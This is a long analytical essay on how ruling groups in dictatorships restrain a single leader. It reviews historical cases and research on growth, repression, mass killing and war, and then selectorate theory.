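Xi took about ten years to undo most of the rules that Deng's generation had designed to prevent one-man rule, while Venice's nobles kept theirs for five centuries. The other ruling groups tried several of the same rules, with mixed results.

| Device | Where rulers tried it | Did it hold? | What broke or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
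| Separate top offices | Soviet Union from 1964, Argentina from 1978, China in the 1980s | Yes in the Soviet Union, three years in Argentina, until the crisis of 1989 in China | Galtieri became president and kept the army. China's elders gave Jiang several posts after Tiananmen |
| Unanimity | Chile's junta, for laws | Yes, until 1990 | It did not cover the ministries, the army or the secret police |
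| Rotation or term limits | Venice's councils, Argentina's commanders, China's state presidency | Yes in Venice, mostly in Argentina, until 2018 in China | Xi dominated the party by the time the legislature repealed the limit |
| Appointments outside the leader's control | Venice by lots and votes, Argentina by thirds, China partly by straw polls | Yes in Venice and Argentina, for two congresses in China | Xi replaced the polls with private interviews |
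| Independent armed forces | Chile, Argentina, Rome after 43 BC, Sudan | Yes in Chile and Argentina, seven years in Rome, four in Sudan | Octavian won over Lepidus's soldiers. Sudan's generals went to war over merging their forces |
| Outer body able to overrule the inner one | Venice's Great Council, the Soviet Central Committee, Ethiopia's full Derg | Yes in Venice, in some crises in the Soviet Union, five weeks in Ethiopia | Soviet leaders chose many of the members. Mengistu's men shot his rivals |

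Control of troops decided the outcome in Ethiopia, and control of appointments did almost as much damage elsewhere. *Credible power sharing and the longevity of authoritarian rule* recommends that a dictator let a party choose officials, so that he cannot fill the ruling group with his own people. This works only if the leader does not run the party's personnel office. Stalin and Xi each led the party that made the appointments, so the arrangement gave them more power.

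### How a rule can work without a judge

*The foundations of limited authoritarian government* (Boix and Svolik, 2013) develops Svolik's argument that councils expose a leader's breaches but restrain him only if his allies could also rebel.

Suppose that a leader owes his allies half of the regime's income, which is 100 in a good year and 40 in a bad one, and that only he sees the accounts. Allies who receive 20 cannot tell whether the year was bad or whether he kept 80 out of 100. If they revolt, they succeed three times in four, and a successful revolt leaves him with nothing. To make cheating unprofitable, they must revolt at least half the time when they receive 20. A leader who cheats in a good year then keeps at most 80 × (1 − ½ × ¾) = 50 on average, which is what an honest leader keeps. But the allies will also sometimes revolt against a leader who honestly reported a bad year.

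If the allies sit on a council that sees the accounts, they can avoid needless revolts and rise only when the leader cheats. Cheating then brings him an expected 80 × ¼ = 20, less than the 50 he keeps by being honest, so he pays what he owes and nobody revolts. But if he builds up a loyal guard and a revolt succeeds only one time in four, cheating is worth 80 × ¾ = 60, which is more than 50. He cheats even though the whole council can see it, because the council does not make the allies any stronger.

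The example treats the allies as one person, but an ally who revolts alone will probably die, so each must believe that others will join. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell 2023), a survey of this research, describes a model of this problem by the economist Roger Myerson. In the model, a ruler's agents take risks for him only if they trust him to reward them afterwards. If they can talk to one another in a court or council, they all learn when he cheats one of them, and they can punish him together. The ruler gains from creating such a body because his agents then work harder for him. Talking is not enough, though, since Merino and Mendoza knew what was being done to Leigh in 1978 and helped Pinochet do it.

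A ruler can also give rivals troops or ministries of their own. This makes his promises more believable, but Meng and colleagues point out that the rivals can use the troops to overthrow him even if he has kept his promises. They conclude that a ruler shares power only if his rivals can punish him for refusing, they are willing to leave him alone if he agrees, and he prefers a smaller, secure share to a larger one he may lose. The last condition can fail even when sharing power would keep him safe, because a ruler who wants money more than years in office may take what he can and risk a revolt.

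### Successors and rival ministers in Africa

Anne Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020) tests which rules work, using data on 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2010. She records whether the constitution names a successor or limits the leader's terms, and whether the leader has filled powerful posts, such as vice president and defence minister, and kept the same people in them. She leaves out parties and legislatures because nearly all dictatorships have them. Between 1946 and 2008, autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87 per cent of the time and a legislature 85 per cent of the time. Clay Wescott (2021), reviewing the book, praises her measures for depending less than most on experts' opinions.

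Tanzania and Guinea show why Meng chose these measures. After independence, both countries had a single ruling party, scheduled elections and a legislature that met regularly. Tanzania's constitution also limited presidents to two terms and made the vice president the successor, and its presidents kept the main cabinet posts filled. Guinea's president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, had no clear successor and left the posts of prime minister and defence minister empty for more than half of his rule. When he died in 1984, the army seized power and dissolved the party and the legislature. Tanzania's ruling party is still in office. When President John Magufuli died in 2021, after Meng's book came out, the vice president took over within two days.

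*Accessing the State*, an earlier paper by Meng, uses a model to explain why a dictator would give rivals such posts. A leader and a rival divide an income of 1 in each of two years. The rival can revolt, but a fight destroys a tenth of the income. Suppose the rival has an 85 per cent chance of winning this year. The winner keeps what is left of both years' income, so revolt is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.85 = 1.53 to him. The leader can pay him at most 1 this year, and next year she will pay only what his strength then forces her to pay. His chance of winning next year could be anything from zero to 90 per cent, with an average of 45 per cent, so he can expect about 0.41 that year. He revolts because the most he can expect from the leader over the two years is about 1.41, which is less than 1.53.

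The leader can prevent this by making the rival defence minister. If the post guarantees the rival at least a 28 per cent chance next year, his average chance rises to 59 per cent. Next year is then worth 0.53 to him, which brings the total to 1.53, and he accepts. With these numbers, a leader whose rival has less than a 78 per cent chance this year can buy him off with money alone, so only leaders who start out weak bind themselves by giving up a post.

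Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire fit this pattern. Ahmadou Ahidjo, Cameroon's first president, was unpopular and owed his position to the French, so he gave ministries to leaders from other regions and parties. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, a hero of the independence movement, left Côte d'Ivoire's vice presidency vacant and ruled for 33 years. Because strong leaders like him can last without rules, comparing all leaders by their time in office would be misleading. Meng therefore asks whether rules help leaders who start out weak.

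Meng finds that weak leaders who accepted limits on their power faced fewer coup attempts, and that regimes with succession rules were more likely to hand over power peacefully. Term limits made little difference, because they remove a leader without determining who comes next. In *Winning the Game of Thrones* (2021), she adds that the successor needs independent resources. African regimes that named the vice president as successor had more peaceful transitions, whereas naming someone without a power base did not help.

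Other work is less favourable to named successors. *Last Step to the Throne* models a ruler who grows less tolerant of an heir as the heir gains power. In this model, a fixed order of succession can make conflict more likely because it restricts the ruler's choice. Lee, in an undergraduate thesis at the University of California, San Diego, finds that authoritarian regimes had formal successors only about 21 per cent of the time between 1966 and 2023. Lee argues that formal successors would be more common if they made rulers safer. But they could make rulers safer and still be uncommon, because strong rulers in Meng's model do not need them.

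A larger difficulty is that a regime can avoid coups and hand over power by the rules without sharing it. In 1982 President Ahidjo of Cameroon resigned, and his prime minister, Paul Biya, succeeded him as the constitution required. Biya then fell out with Ahidjo, survived a coup attempt in 1984, and used the presidency to dominate the country. He had the legislature abolish presidential term limits in 2008 and ruled for more than forty years.

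### Do rules restrain leaders or only record their weakness?

Some scholars, including the political scientist Thomas Pepinsky, doubt that such rules have much effect of their own. On this view, a leader agrees to rules because strong rivals force him to, and those rivals would have restrained him even without the rules. When the rivals weaken, he ignores or changes the rules. China's presidential term limit had not constrained anyone as powerful as Xi before he had it abolished.

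Meng replies that a post changes the balance of power as well as reflecting it. A defence minister who meets the generals every week builds a following, and other officials know whom to rally around if the leader breaks his word. This is plausible, but only if the leader leaves him in the post long enough. Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov, his defence minister, four months after Zhukov had helped him stay in power.

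The African data cannot fully settle whether the rules produced the stability that Meng credits to them. Two leaders who both look weak in the data may face rivals of very different strength, and the one with stronger rivals will give up more posts. The rivals' strength may then account for some of that stability. Meng and colleagues also concede that a leader who obeys a rule for fear of revolt looks just like one who obeys it out of habit.

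The two views lead to different predictions about a leader who grows stronger after the group has adopted a rule. He should soon be able to ignore the rule if rules only reflect the balance of power, but it should still constrain him for a time if rules have some effect of their own.

Mexico under the PRI is the best evidence that a rule can keep a ruling group from falling under one member. Presidents served a single six-year term, and all eleven who took office between 1934 and 1994 left on time, although they dominated the party and chose their own successors. In the early 1950s President Miguel Alemán considered a second term, but he backed down after former president Lázaro Cárdenas rallied discontented members of the elite behind another candidate. Cárdenas's large following also mattered, but the term limit gave those followers an obvious moment to object and a reason that everyone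 in the party would recognise.

China, the Soviet Union and Chile offer weaker evidence. Jiang handed the party leadership to Hu Jintao, Deng's choice, in 2002, but kept command of the army for two more years. Brezhnev left the premiership to others, but he did not need the post to stay in power. Pinochet was far stronger in 1988 than in 1973 and still complied with the rules of succession, but his colleagues had kept their own forces, so the case does not show whether the rules or those forces restrained him.

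A newer statistical test favours the balance of power. In *In the Shadows of Great Men*, Jiang, Xi and Xie examine what happens to a ruler's power when an influential predecessor dies. Formal rules usually stay the same after such a death, so they cannot explain a sudden change in the ruler's power. The researchers measure that power each year by comparing how many publications in Google's book database mention the ruler with how many mention the country's most prominent other politician. Their main sample covers 127 regimes between 1950 and 2019 and excludes founding rulers, who had no predecessor.

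While a predecessor from the same regime was alive, a ruler's power was lower by about 17 per cent of a standard deviation in the short run and 24 per cent in the long run. The effect appeared only where the predecessor had left office more or less by consent, and it seemed to come from limits on the ruler's freedom to appoint and dismiss senior officials. The effects are modest, and the measure of power, mentions in books, also reflects fame. Still, Jiang and colleagues show that a ruler can gain power when a predecessor dies, even if the rules stay the same.

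Rules therefore seem to do more than reflect who already holds power, but they work only when people can act on them. In Mexico a well-known rule helped Alemán's opponents combine against him. In Ethiopia the rules of December 1976 were just as clear, but they were useless to men whom Mengistu's supporters could arrest on the spot.

### The costs of restraint

A veto that stops a would-be dictator can also stop a sensible policy. Suppose each member has an 80 per cent chance of approving a good proposal, independently of the others. If approval had to be unanimous, a junta of four would pass it 41 per cent of the time and a committee of nine only 13 per cent. By majority vote, the committee of nine would pass it 98 per cent of the time. Real members bargain, so these figures exaggerate the deadlock, but bargaining causes problems of its own. Hu Jintao's colleagues avoided deadlock by endorsing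 one another's projects, and Argentina's commanders bought weapons for all three services while the deficit grew.

Groups with many vetoes are also slow, as Argentina's three services were in coordinating the Falklands War. Smaller bodies, such as Venice's Council of Ten and the few Soviet leaders who decided to invade Afghanistan, could act quickly, but colleagues who might have caught their mistakes learned too little or too late. A group that delegates urgent matters to a smaller body gives up some of the protection it gained by sharing power, and has to watch that body as closely as it watches its leader.

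Security of office has a similar drawback. It reassures rivals that they will not go to prison if they lose a power struggle, but it also kept the ailing Brezhnev in place and protected Zhou Yongkang while he ran China's police. Making removal easier creates another risk, since colleagues can use the power to oust a critic, as three of Chile's commanders did to Leigh.

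## What data on many countries show about growth, repression, mass killing and war

Political scientists have classified almost every dictatorship since the Second World War and compared their records year by year, because a few famous regimes cannot show whether rulers usually govern better when colleagues can check them. In most of these comparisons, checked rulers have better records on growth, repression and war. But researchers often disagree about which dictatorships one person controlled, and few of the regimes they compare were true juntas.

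### How to tell who rules alone

The best-known classification, by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, sorts dictatorships by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security services. Control may lie with a party, the officer corps, a royal family or, in personalist regimes, a narrower group around one dictator. Coders answer a list of yes-or-no questions for each type, and a regime that scores high on several is classed as a hybrid. The label applies to a whole regime, so China counts as a party regime under both Mao and Hu Jintao.

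The same three scholars later built an index that scores each dictator every year. The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* lists items from a version of it, including whether the dictator personally controls the security services and senior appointments, has created a paramilitary force, promotes officers only for loyalty and purges the military. A statistical model combines the answers into one score, treating each as an imperfect sign of the dictator's personal power.

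Jennifer Gandhi and Jane Lawrence Sumner built a rival index from more visible facts, such as how many posts the ruler holds, whether close relatives hold office, and whether the ruler has a party and where it came from. Their model smooths each ruler's scores over time, so one unusual year has little effect.

These measures agree only weakly. Blattman and colleagues converted them, along with three broader measures of limits on rulers, into yes-or-no labels for each year. The six measures of personalism correlate with one another at only 0.12 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement, while eight common measures of whether a country is an autocracy correlate at 0.73 to 0.92. The correlation between the Gandhi–Sumner index and the yearly index by Geddes, Wright and Frantz is about 0.125. If each of those two labelled half of all autocracies personalist, they would agree on about 56 per cent of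 cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Measures can also agree and be wrong, as they are about Pinochet's Chile if Barros is right that the junta still constrained him.

A further problem is that there have been so few juntas. *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright 2014) compares two datasets for 1946 to 2008. One has 1,737 country-years (one country in one year) under a military officer. The other has only 575 in which fellow officers could restrain the dictator, and even those include some hybrids of military and personal rule. Juntas are also short-lived, so many of those years fall close to a coup or a crisis.

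### Economic growth

The most comprehensive study of growth, by Blattman and colleagues, covers 176 countries from 1961 to 2010. Annual growth averaged 2.40 per cent in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones. At those rates, an income of $1,000 would grow in fifty years to about $3,130 under an institutionalised autocracy and $1,970 under a personalist one.

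Countries with personalist rulers may differ from others in many ways, so the main analysis compares each country with itself as its regime changes:

log income = a × autocracy + p × personalist + income in the four previous years + country effect + year effect

The variable "autocracy" is 1 for any autocracy and 0 for a democracy, and "personalist" is 1 only for personalist autocracies. So *a* measures how institutionalised autocracies differ from democracies, and *p* measures how personalist autocracies differ from institutionalised ones. The country effect controls for permanent features such as geography, and the year effect controls for worldwide booms and slumps. Past income controls for the downturns that often precede a change of regime.

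Blattman and colleagues ran this test with seven pairs of measures. The table gives the estimated percentage difference in income per person in the first year after a change of regime. An asterisk marks estimates significant at the 1 per cent level.

| Measure of personalism | Source for autocracy | Institutionalised autocracy against democracy | Personalist against institutionalised | Personalist against democracy |
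|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi–Sumner index | Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland | +0.03 | −0.99* | −0.96* |
| Gandhi–Sumner index | Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson | −0.05 | −1.10* | −1.15* |
| Geddes–Wright–Frantz categories | Same team | +0.39 | −0.64 | −0.24 |
| Geddes–Wright–Frantz yearly index | Same team | 0.00 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Limits on the executive | Polity | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
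| Concentration of power in the executive | V-Dem | −0.20 | +0.23 | +0.03 |
| Number of veto players | Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland | −0.04 | −0.86* | −0.90* |

Institutionalised autocracies never grow at a significantly different rate from democracies. Personalist autocracies grow significantly more slowly in three of the seven tests, but two of those three use the same index, so only two of the six measures of personalism show a clear difference. Personalist autocracies also appear to grow more slowly under the Geddes–Wright–Frantz categories, and that difference usually becomes significant with other sources of income data.

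The other three measures show no penalty. For the yearly index by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, the margin of error runs from about −0.5 to +0.8 per cent, which rules out a loss of 1 per cent. This is a problem for the theory, because that index comes closest to recording who controls the soldiers and posts that colleagues would need to remove a ruler. With some alternative income data, the V-Dem measure shows personalist autocracies doing significantly better than institutionalised ones.

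Blattman and colleagues checked several other explanations. Their estimates stayed similar when they left out planned economies, dropped one country at a time or accounted for changes of leader. They found no consistent sign that personalist regimes report their income less honestly than other governments.

How personal rule might slow growth is less clear. When it is measured with the Gandhi–Sumner index, personalist autocracies have roughly 4 per cent less private investment than institutionalised ones. Their chance of riots in a given year is also 9 percentage points higher, where the average across all countries is 25 per cent. When it is measured by the number of veto players, the differences appear instead in schooling, child mortality and civil war. Investors may fear that an unchecked ruler will seize their property, and a ruler who needs few supporters may neglect services that benefit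 everyone. But the support for each explanation depends on the measure used, which makes both weaker than an explanation that holds under either measure.

The study's result supports having parties and legislatures that can restrain a ruler. It does not show that three officers manage an economy better than one, because the study's personalist category can include rule by a small elite. The measure of veto players also counts only branches of government that can block a change of policy, and about three-quarters of the observations for autocracies score zero. When a junta closes Congress, as Argentina's did, the measure does not count the vetoes its commanders hold over one another.

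The method also cannot completely rule out reverse causation. It assumes that past income captures everything about the economy that might affect both the form of rule and later growth. If a ruler takes emergency powers because a war or debt crisis is approaching, the regime will look responsible for a slump that was coming anyway. Overall, there is moderate evidence that unchecked rule reduces growth, but almost none that replacing one ruler with a few would raise it.

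### Volatile growth and the credit due to rulers

Average growth rates hide how widely dictatorships differ. In the data used by Blattman and colleagues, yearly growth varied much more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, used data on more than 180 countries and territories going back as far as 1789. He found that growth varied more among autocracies than among democracies, both between countries and within the same country over time. Single-party regimes also grew faster than personalist regimes and monarchies.

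One explanation is that an unchecked ruler's talents and mistakes have more effect. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested this in 2005 by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so any unusual change in growth afterwards probably reflects the change of leader. They found such changes after the deaths of autocrats, especially those with the fewest constraints, but not of democratic leaders.

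That result shows some autocrats matter, but not which ones. Easterly and Pennings question how much credit individual autocrats deserve for growth. They note that scholars and journalists readily praise Deng Xiaoping, Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew and Rwanda's Paul Kagame for booms under their rule.

A ruler can have an impressive growth record by chance alone. Suppose growth in every country varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A ten-year average then has a standard deviation of 5 ÷ √10, or about 1.6 points. Among a hundred rulers who each govern for ten years and have no effect on growth, about five will average at least 2.6 points above normal, and historians are likely to remember those five.

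Bad rulers are easier to identify than good ones. Autocrats with apparently good records mostly inherited economies that were already growing well, whereas autocrats who damaged growth are more common than chance would predict. If that is right, removing checks on rulers leads to severe economic damage more often than to exceptional growth.

The evidence on policy is thinner than the evidence on growth. Blattman and colleagues find little evidence that personalism affects inflation crises, trade or market reform, although in theory a ruler who answers to nobody can reverse policy at will. It is well established that growth varies more under autocracy than under democracy, but much less certain that it varies more under one ruler than under a small group, because most studies do not compare the two directly.

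### Repression

*Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2020) uses a graded measure of personalism and concludes that repression increases as a dictator gains personal power. Much earlier work instead compared types of regime, so it could miss a leader's gradual takeover.

Part of the link between personal power and repression may come from how researchers measure personal power. An index that counts purges of officers and control of the security services already includes some of what people mean by repression. Cause and effect can also run the other way. A ruler may arrest rivals to become dominant, or use an armed opposition as a reason to repress and centralise, and Mengistu did both in 1977.

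Earlier studies suggest that party rule is milder than personal rule, but they offer little evidence that juntas are milder too. Geddes and colleagues summarise 2007 work by Christian Davenport that separated limits on civil liberties from torture, imprisonment, disappearance and execution. Party regimes did less of both than personalist regimes. Military regimes restricted civil liberties less than personalist regimes did, but they tortured, imprisoned and killed as much as other autocracies. A 1999 study by Steven Poe and colleagues found more human rights violations under military control than under civilian government, but it did not separate juntas from strongmen.

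Officers often dislike using soldiers against their own people and fear that the soldiers will refuse to fire, so many regimes give this work to a separate security agency. Geddes and colleagues cite Pablo Policzer's research on Chile, where some regional commanders killed suspected leftists after the 1973 coup while others followed the old legal rules and treated prisoners humanely. National data don't show such differences between regions.

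The data may also combine different methods of repression. Alemán, a political scientist at Fordham University, asks why some dictatorships use extrajudicial violence while others rely on more conventional repression. Argentina's junta, for example, relied far more on secret killing than on its military courts.

Both older and newer studies find more repression under personal rule than under party rule, so the case against personal rule is fairly strong on this point. But Blattman and colleagues caution that personalist regimes are not necessarily more repressive than institutionalised ones. The case for juntas is weak, since the best comparison finds them no better than other autocracies on torture and killing.

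### Mass killing

Mass killings are rare enough that a different definition can change a study's result. Rudolph Rummel's count of "democide" covers any deliberate killing of unarmed people by a government. Barbara Harff's narrower list covers genocides and "politicides", campaigns to destroy an ethnic, religious or political group. Frank Wayman and Atsushi Tago compared the two in 2010, using cases from 1949 to 1987. Autocracies, especially communist ones, were more likely to begin mass killing under Rummel's definition, but the difference was not statistically significant under Harff's.

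Communist governments are party regimes, so the type that looks mildest in studies of everyday repression includes some of the deadliest governments in history. *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* (Kim 2016), a study of war, uses Cambodia from 1975 as an example of a purely party-based dictatorship. The Khmer Rouge caused between 1.5 and 2 million deaths in this country of about eight million people between 1975 and 1979. The same label also covers the Cambodian governments that followed.

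One possible explanation is that the label hides a change in who ruled. Mao dominated China's party during its worst years, and Pol Pot purged many of the Khmer Rouge's own leaders. But this reasoning can become circular, because a scholar who sees a massacre may look harder for a dictator behind it. To avoid that, researchers would need to establish who could overrule whom before the killing began, which they often cannot do for secretive regimes.

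Some evidence favors limiting rulers' power. Michael Colaresi and Sabine Carey found in 2008 that larger security forces were associated with a higher risk of genocide where the executive was unconstrained, and a lower risk where it was constrained. But the constraints they considered include courts and legislatures as well as a dictator's colleagues, so the result does not show that a junta would restrain itself.

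War may affect the risk of mass killing more than the form of government does. Benjamin Valentino and colleagues found in 2004 that governments were much more likely to kill civilians on a large scale when they faced strong guerrilla movements with popular support. Geddes and colleagues report Hanne Fjelde's finding that civil war is more likely under military, personalist and royal rule than under a dominant party, with only small differences among the first three. The risk also rose the longer the military stayed in power, which makes it less likely that officers had simply taken over countries already close to civil war.

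The evidence on mass killing is too weak to rank personalist, military and party regimes. It fits the view that an unchecked ruler is dangerous during a war, but it is no reason to assume that several rulers would stop a massacre they all wanted.

### War

Jessica Weeks, in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), divides dictatorships into four types by whether colleagues can punish the leader and whether the regime is civilian or military. If colleagues can punish the leader, a civilian regime is called a machine, such as China after Mao, and a military regime is called a junta. If they cannot, a civilian leader is called a boss, such as Saddam Hussein, and an officer is called a strongman, such as Uganda's Idi Amin.

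Weeks expects a leader to be more careful about wars he might lose if his colleagues can remove him. But officers are quicker than civilians to see threats and to believe that force will work, so a junta should restrain its leader less than a machine does. Bosses and strongmen have no such colleagues, and men who fight their way to sole power tend to be unusually ambitious and violent. She therefore predicts that strongmen and bosses will start the most conflicts, juntas fewer and machines the fewest. She found that machines were no more aggressive than democracies.

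Other scholars agree that military rulers are more warlike but explain it differently. Brian Lai and Dan Slater argue that officers without a strong party feel insecure and use conflicts abroad to gain support at home. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans point out that military rulers are more likely than civilian ones to face prison or death after losing power, and so are less willing to make concessions that might weaken them.

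Kim objects that dangerous borders may produce both juntas and wars. A country with a hostile neighbour builds a large army, which is better able to seize power. Juntas were two to three times as likely to emerge in countries with territorial rivals as in countries with no rivals. To test whether this explains juntas' record of conflict, Kim examined whether states started militarised disputes with other states, meaning a threat, display or use of force. The data included nearly 850,000 observations between 1946 and 2000, each covering one state's behaviour towards one other state in one year.

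The table shows the odds of starting a dispute, converted from Kim's estimates so that a democracy equals 1.

| Type | Basic comparison | Adjusted for territorial rivalries | Also adjusted for lasting differences between pairs of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Junta | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Strongman | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Boss | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

In the basic comparison, juntas are significantly more aggressive than machines, as Weeks predicted. Once Kim adjusts for territorial rivalries, the difference is no longer significant, and with the final adjustment juntas appear slightly less aggressive than machines. Machines also no longer resemble democracies. But bosses are the most aggressive type in every comparison, and in the last column their odds of aggression are about twice those of machines.

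Kim tested the argument by separating disputes over territory from other disputes. Juntas were more aggressive than machines only over territory, as we would expect if dangerous borders explain their aggression. If officers simply liked using force, juntas should have started more disputes of every kind. Argentina's junta fits this pattern, since both its near-war with Chile and its invasion of the Falklands were over islands.

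This does not fully clear juntas. As Kim acknowledges, military governments may create or prolong territorial rivalries, and adjusting for a rivalry that a junta helped to cause would hide part of its effect. Kim also counts Indonesia from 1967 to 1999 and Paraguay from 1955 to 1993 as juntas, although Suharto and Alfredo Stroessner dominated those countries for most of that time. Kim got a similar result with the original categories of Geddes, Wright and Frantz.

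Militarised disputes include many minor incidents, so Kim repeated the tests with uses of force and with international crises, and still found no sign that military rule itself makes a state more aggressive. Geddes and colleagues conclude that strongmen start more full-scale wars than juntas or civilian dictators, perhaps because strongmen have more reason to fear what will happen to them if they lose power.

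There is good evidence that civilian dictators are less likely to start a conflict if their colleagues can remove them. Shared leadership does not rule out aggression, however. The Soviet Politburo invaded Afghanistan, and according to Shirk, shared leadership made China more assertive at sea. The evidence for military governments is much weaker. In Kim's final comparison, juntas and strongmen differ only slightly, and there are so few true juntas that a few countries with disputed borders could account for the difference.

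## Selectorate theory: how many people a ruler needs to keep satisfied

Selectorate theory focuses on how many supporters a leader needs, whereas most statistical studies of dictatorship focus on who can overrule the leader. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set the theory out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that all leaders, elected or not, want above all to stay in office, and work out when governing well helps a leader do so.

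The selectorate, S, is everyone who could become a member of a winning coalition. The winning coalition, W, is the set of supporters a leader must keep to stay in power. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives three examples. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate that chose his successor consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union, W was small but S was huge, because almost any citizen had a tiny chance of becoming politically important. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, all adults could vote, but Hussein depended on the Republican Guard and his own clan.

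Leaders can spend the state's money on private goods, such as bribes, monopolies and well-paid posts, which only their supporters receive. They can also spend it on public goods, such as clean water or fair courts, which benefit everyone. They keep whatever they do not need to spend.

### Why small coalitions are loyal

Suppose a leader hands out 100 units of private reward a year and the selectorate (S) has 1,000 members. If the winning coalition (W) has 10 members, each gets 10 units. A challenger also needs ten supporters, but once in office he can choose any ten of the thousand. A supporter who defects to him therefore has a 1 per cent chance of a lasting place, worth an average of 0.1 units a year. If W is 500, each supporter gets only 0.2 units, and a defector has a 50 per cent chance of a lasting place, also worth 0.1. A defector therefore gives up 99 per cent of his expected future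 rewards when W is 10, but only half when W is 500.

The challenger can try to make up for this with a large bribe at the start. In the model in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002), he offers to spend everything the state has in his first year. Nobody can hold him to any promise beyond that year. Once in power, he finds out which supporters he likes best and drops the others. The current leader has already made that choice, so her supporters can count on their places.

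This advantage lets the leader keep much of the money. Suppose that the state's income is 100, that it goes only on private goods, and that supporters value a reward next year at 90 per cent of the same reward now. The leader then has to spend

100 × (1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.9 × W/S)

to match the challenger's best offer. That comes to about 10 units when W/S is 1 per cent and about 18 when it is 50 per cent. More patient supporters receive even less, because they care more about the future rewards that only the current leader can guarantee.

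A larger coalition also changes what the leader buys. Suppose she can either divide 100 units among her supporters or use them to provide clean water worth 1 unit to each resident. If she has ten supporters, each would prefer the private payment of 10 units. If she has 500, each payment would be only 0.2 units, so they would prefer the water, which also benefits everyone outside the coalition. Here the leader should switch to public goods once the coalition exceeds 100 people. A leader with 500 supporters need not be kinder than one with ten, since water is a cheaper way to keep 500 people satisfied.

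Leaders and their supporters both prefer a small W, but they disagree about S. A leader wants a small W and a large S, as in a dictatorship that holds rigged elections with universal suffrage, because her supporters are then few and easy to replace. Her supporters want S to be small. If W stays at 10 and S falls from 1,000 to 20, the leader in the formula has to spend 18 units instead of 10, so each supporter's share rises from about 1 to 1.8.

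Juntas and monarchies usually have this combination of small W and small S. Chile's junta shows how the combination can protect a ruler's colleagues. When Pinochet and the other commanders dismissed Leigh, they had to find his replacement among a few air force generals, whereas a Soviet leader could fill most posts from millions of party members.

### Why W is not the number of rulers

Five generals may depend on 200 officers, while one party leader may depend on many thousands of officials. If the two countries are otherwise alike, the theory predicts more public goods under the party leader, even though he rules alone. The model has a single leader and no variable for how many people share the top posts.

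Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate the point with Leopold II, who ruled two countries at once. As king of Belgium he depended on an elected government, and he supported public works and an 1889 law protecting women and children. In the Congo, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, he depended on a hired force with about 400 European officers. The force made the Congolese collect ivory and rubber, and maimed or killed many who missed their quotas. Estimates of the deaths run as high as 10 million, though there was no reliable census.

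The same man ruled both countries, so his character cannot explain the difference, but coalition size is not the only other explanation. Belgian ministers and members of parliament deserve much of the credit for policy at home, and governments with far larger coalitions also abused colonised people who had no vote.

If a dictator who depends on 200 officers brings in four co-rulers who depend on the same 200, W and S do not change. The officers still want the same rewards, and public goods satisfy them no better than before. The theory therefore predicts the same policies as under one ruler, except that five people now divide the money that one used to keep.

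New rulers increase W if they bring supporters the government cannot do without. If each of five commanders needs 200 officers from his own service, and all five must agree, W is 1,000. If any three can govern without the other two, W is 600. Argentina's junta resembled the first case, but its officers were a tiny part of a country of about 26 million, and the services used their vetoes to protect their own companies and weapons budgets. Even Venice's far broader ruling class kept the best trade for itself. W can shrink while the number of rulers stays the same, for instance if advanced AI replaces some of the officers and officials they need.

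A moderate increase in W may also make a regime less stable. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, explain that supporters do worst in medium-sized coalitions, where private rewards are spread thinly but the leader does not yet spend enough on public goods to make up for it. Members may then back a purge, if they expect to survive it, or a reform that makes the coalition much larger.

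These predictions assume that someone can tell who belongs to W. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critique of the theory, doubts that this is possible in dictatorships where no effective rules govern how leaders change, and calls the theory a "blunt instrument" for studying them. In Ethiopia, for example, Mengistu formally needed a majority of the Derg, but in practice he needed only enough armed men to arrest his rivals.

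### Testing the theory

Nobody has counted the supporters that each leader needs, so researchers estimate W from a country's institutions. The original measure gave a government one point for each of four features:

- The regime was not military or partly military.
- The leader had not inherited power or won a rigged, unopposed election.
- People outside a hereditary line could become leader.
- Stable political groups competed for power.

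Neither a lone general nor a three-man junta received the first point, so the measure could not show whether sharing power among officers had any effect.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues used this measure to compare how long leaders survived in office. Small-coalition leaders whose countries had large black markets in currency, a sign of private favours, had a 10 per cent chance of lasting 19 years. Those who delivered peace and fast growth had the same chance of lasting 13.5 years. Large-coalition leaders instead lasted longer with peace and growth, with a 10 per cent chance of reaching 12.5 years, compared with 8 years with large black markets. Early in their tenure, however, small-coalition leaders also did better with peace and growth. Half of them survived five years under those conditions, compared with four years with large black markets.

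The 2003 book tested many more outcomes, and critics soon attacked its statistics. Countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, so a test has to separate the effect of coalition size from the effect of democracy. The book predicted each country's democracy score from W and S, then controlled only for the part of the score that this prediction missed. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, proved that this gives the same estimate of W's effect as leaving democracy out. If W and democracy rise together, and the rise adds two years to life expectancy through W and eight through democracy, the book's method would attribute all ten years to W.

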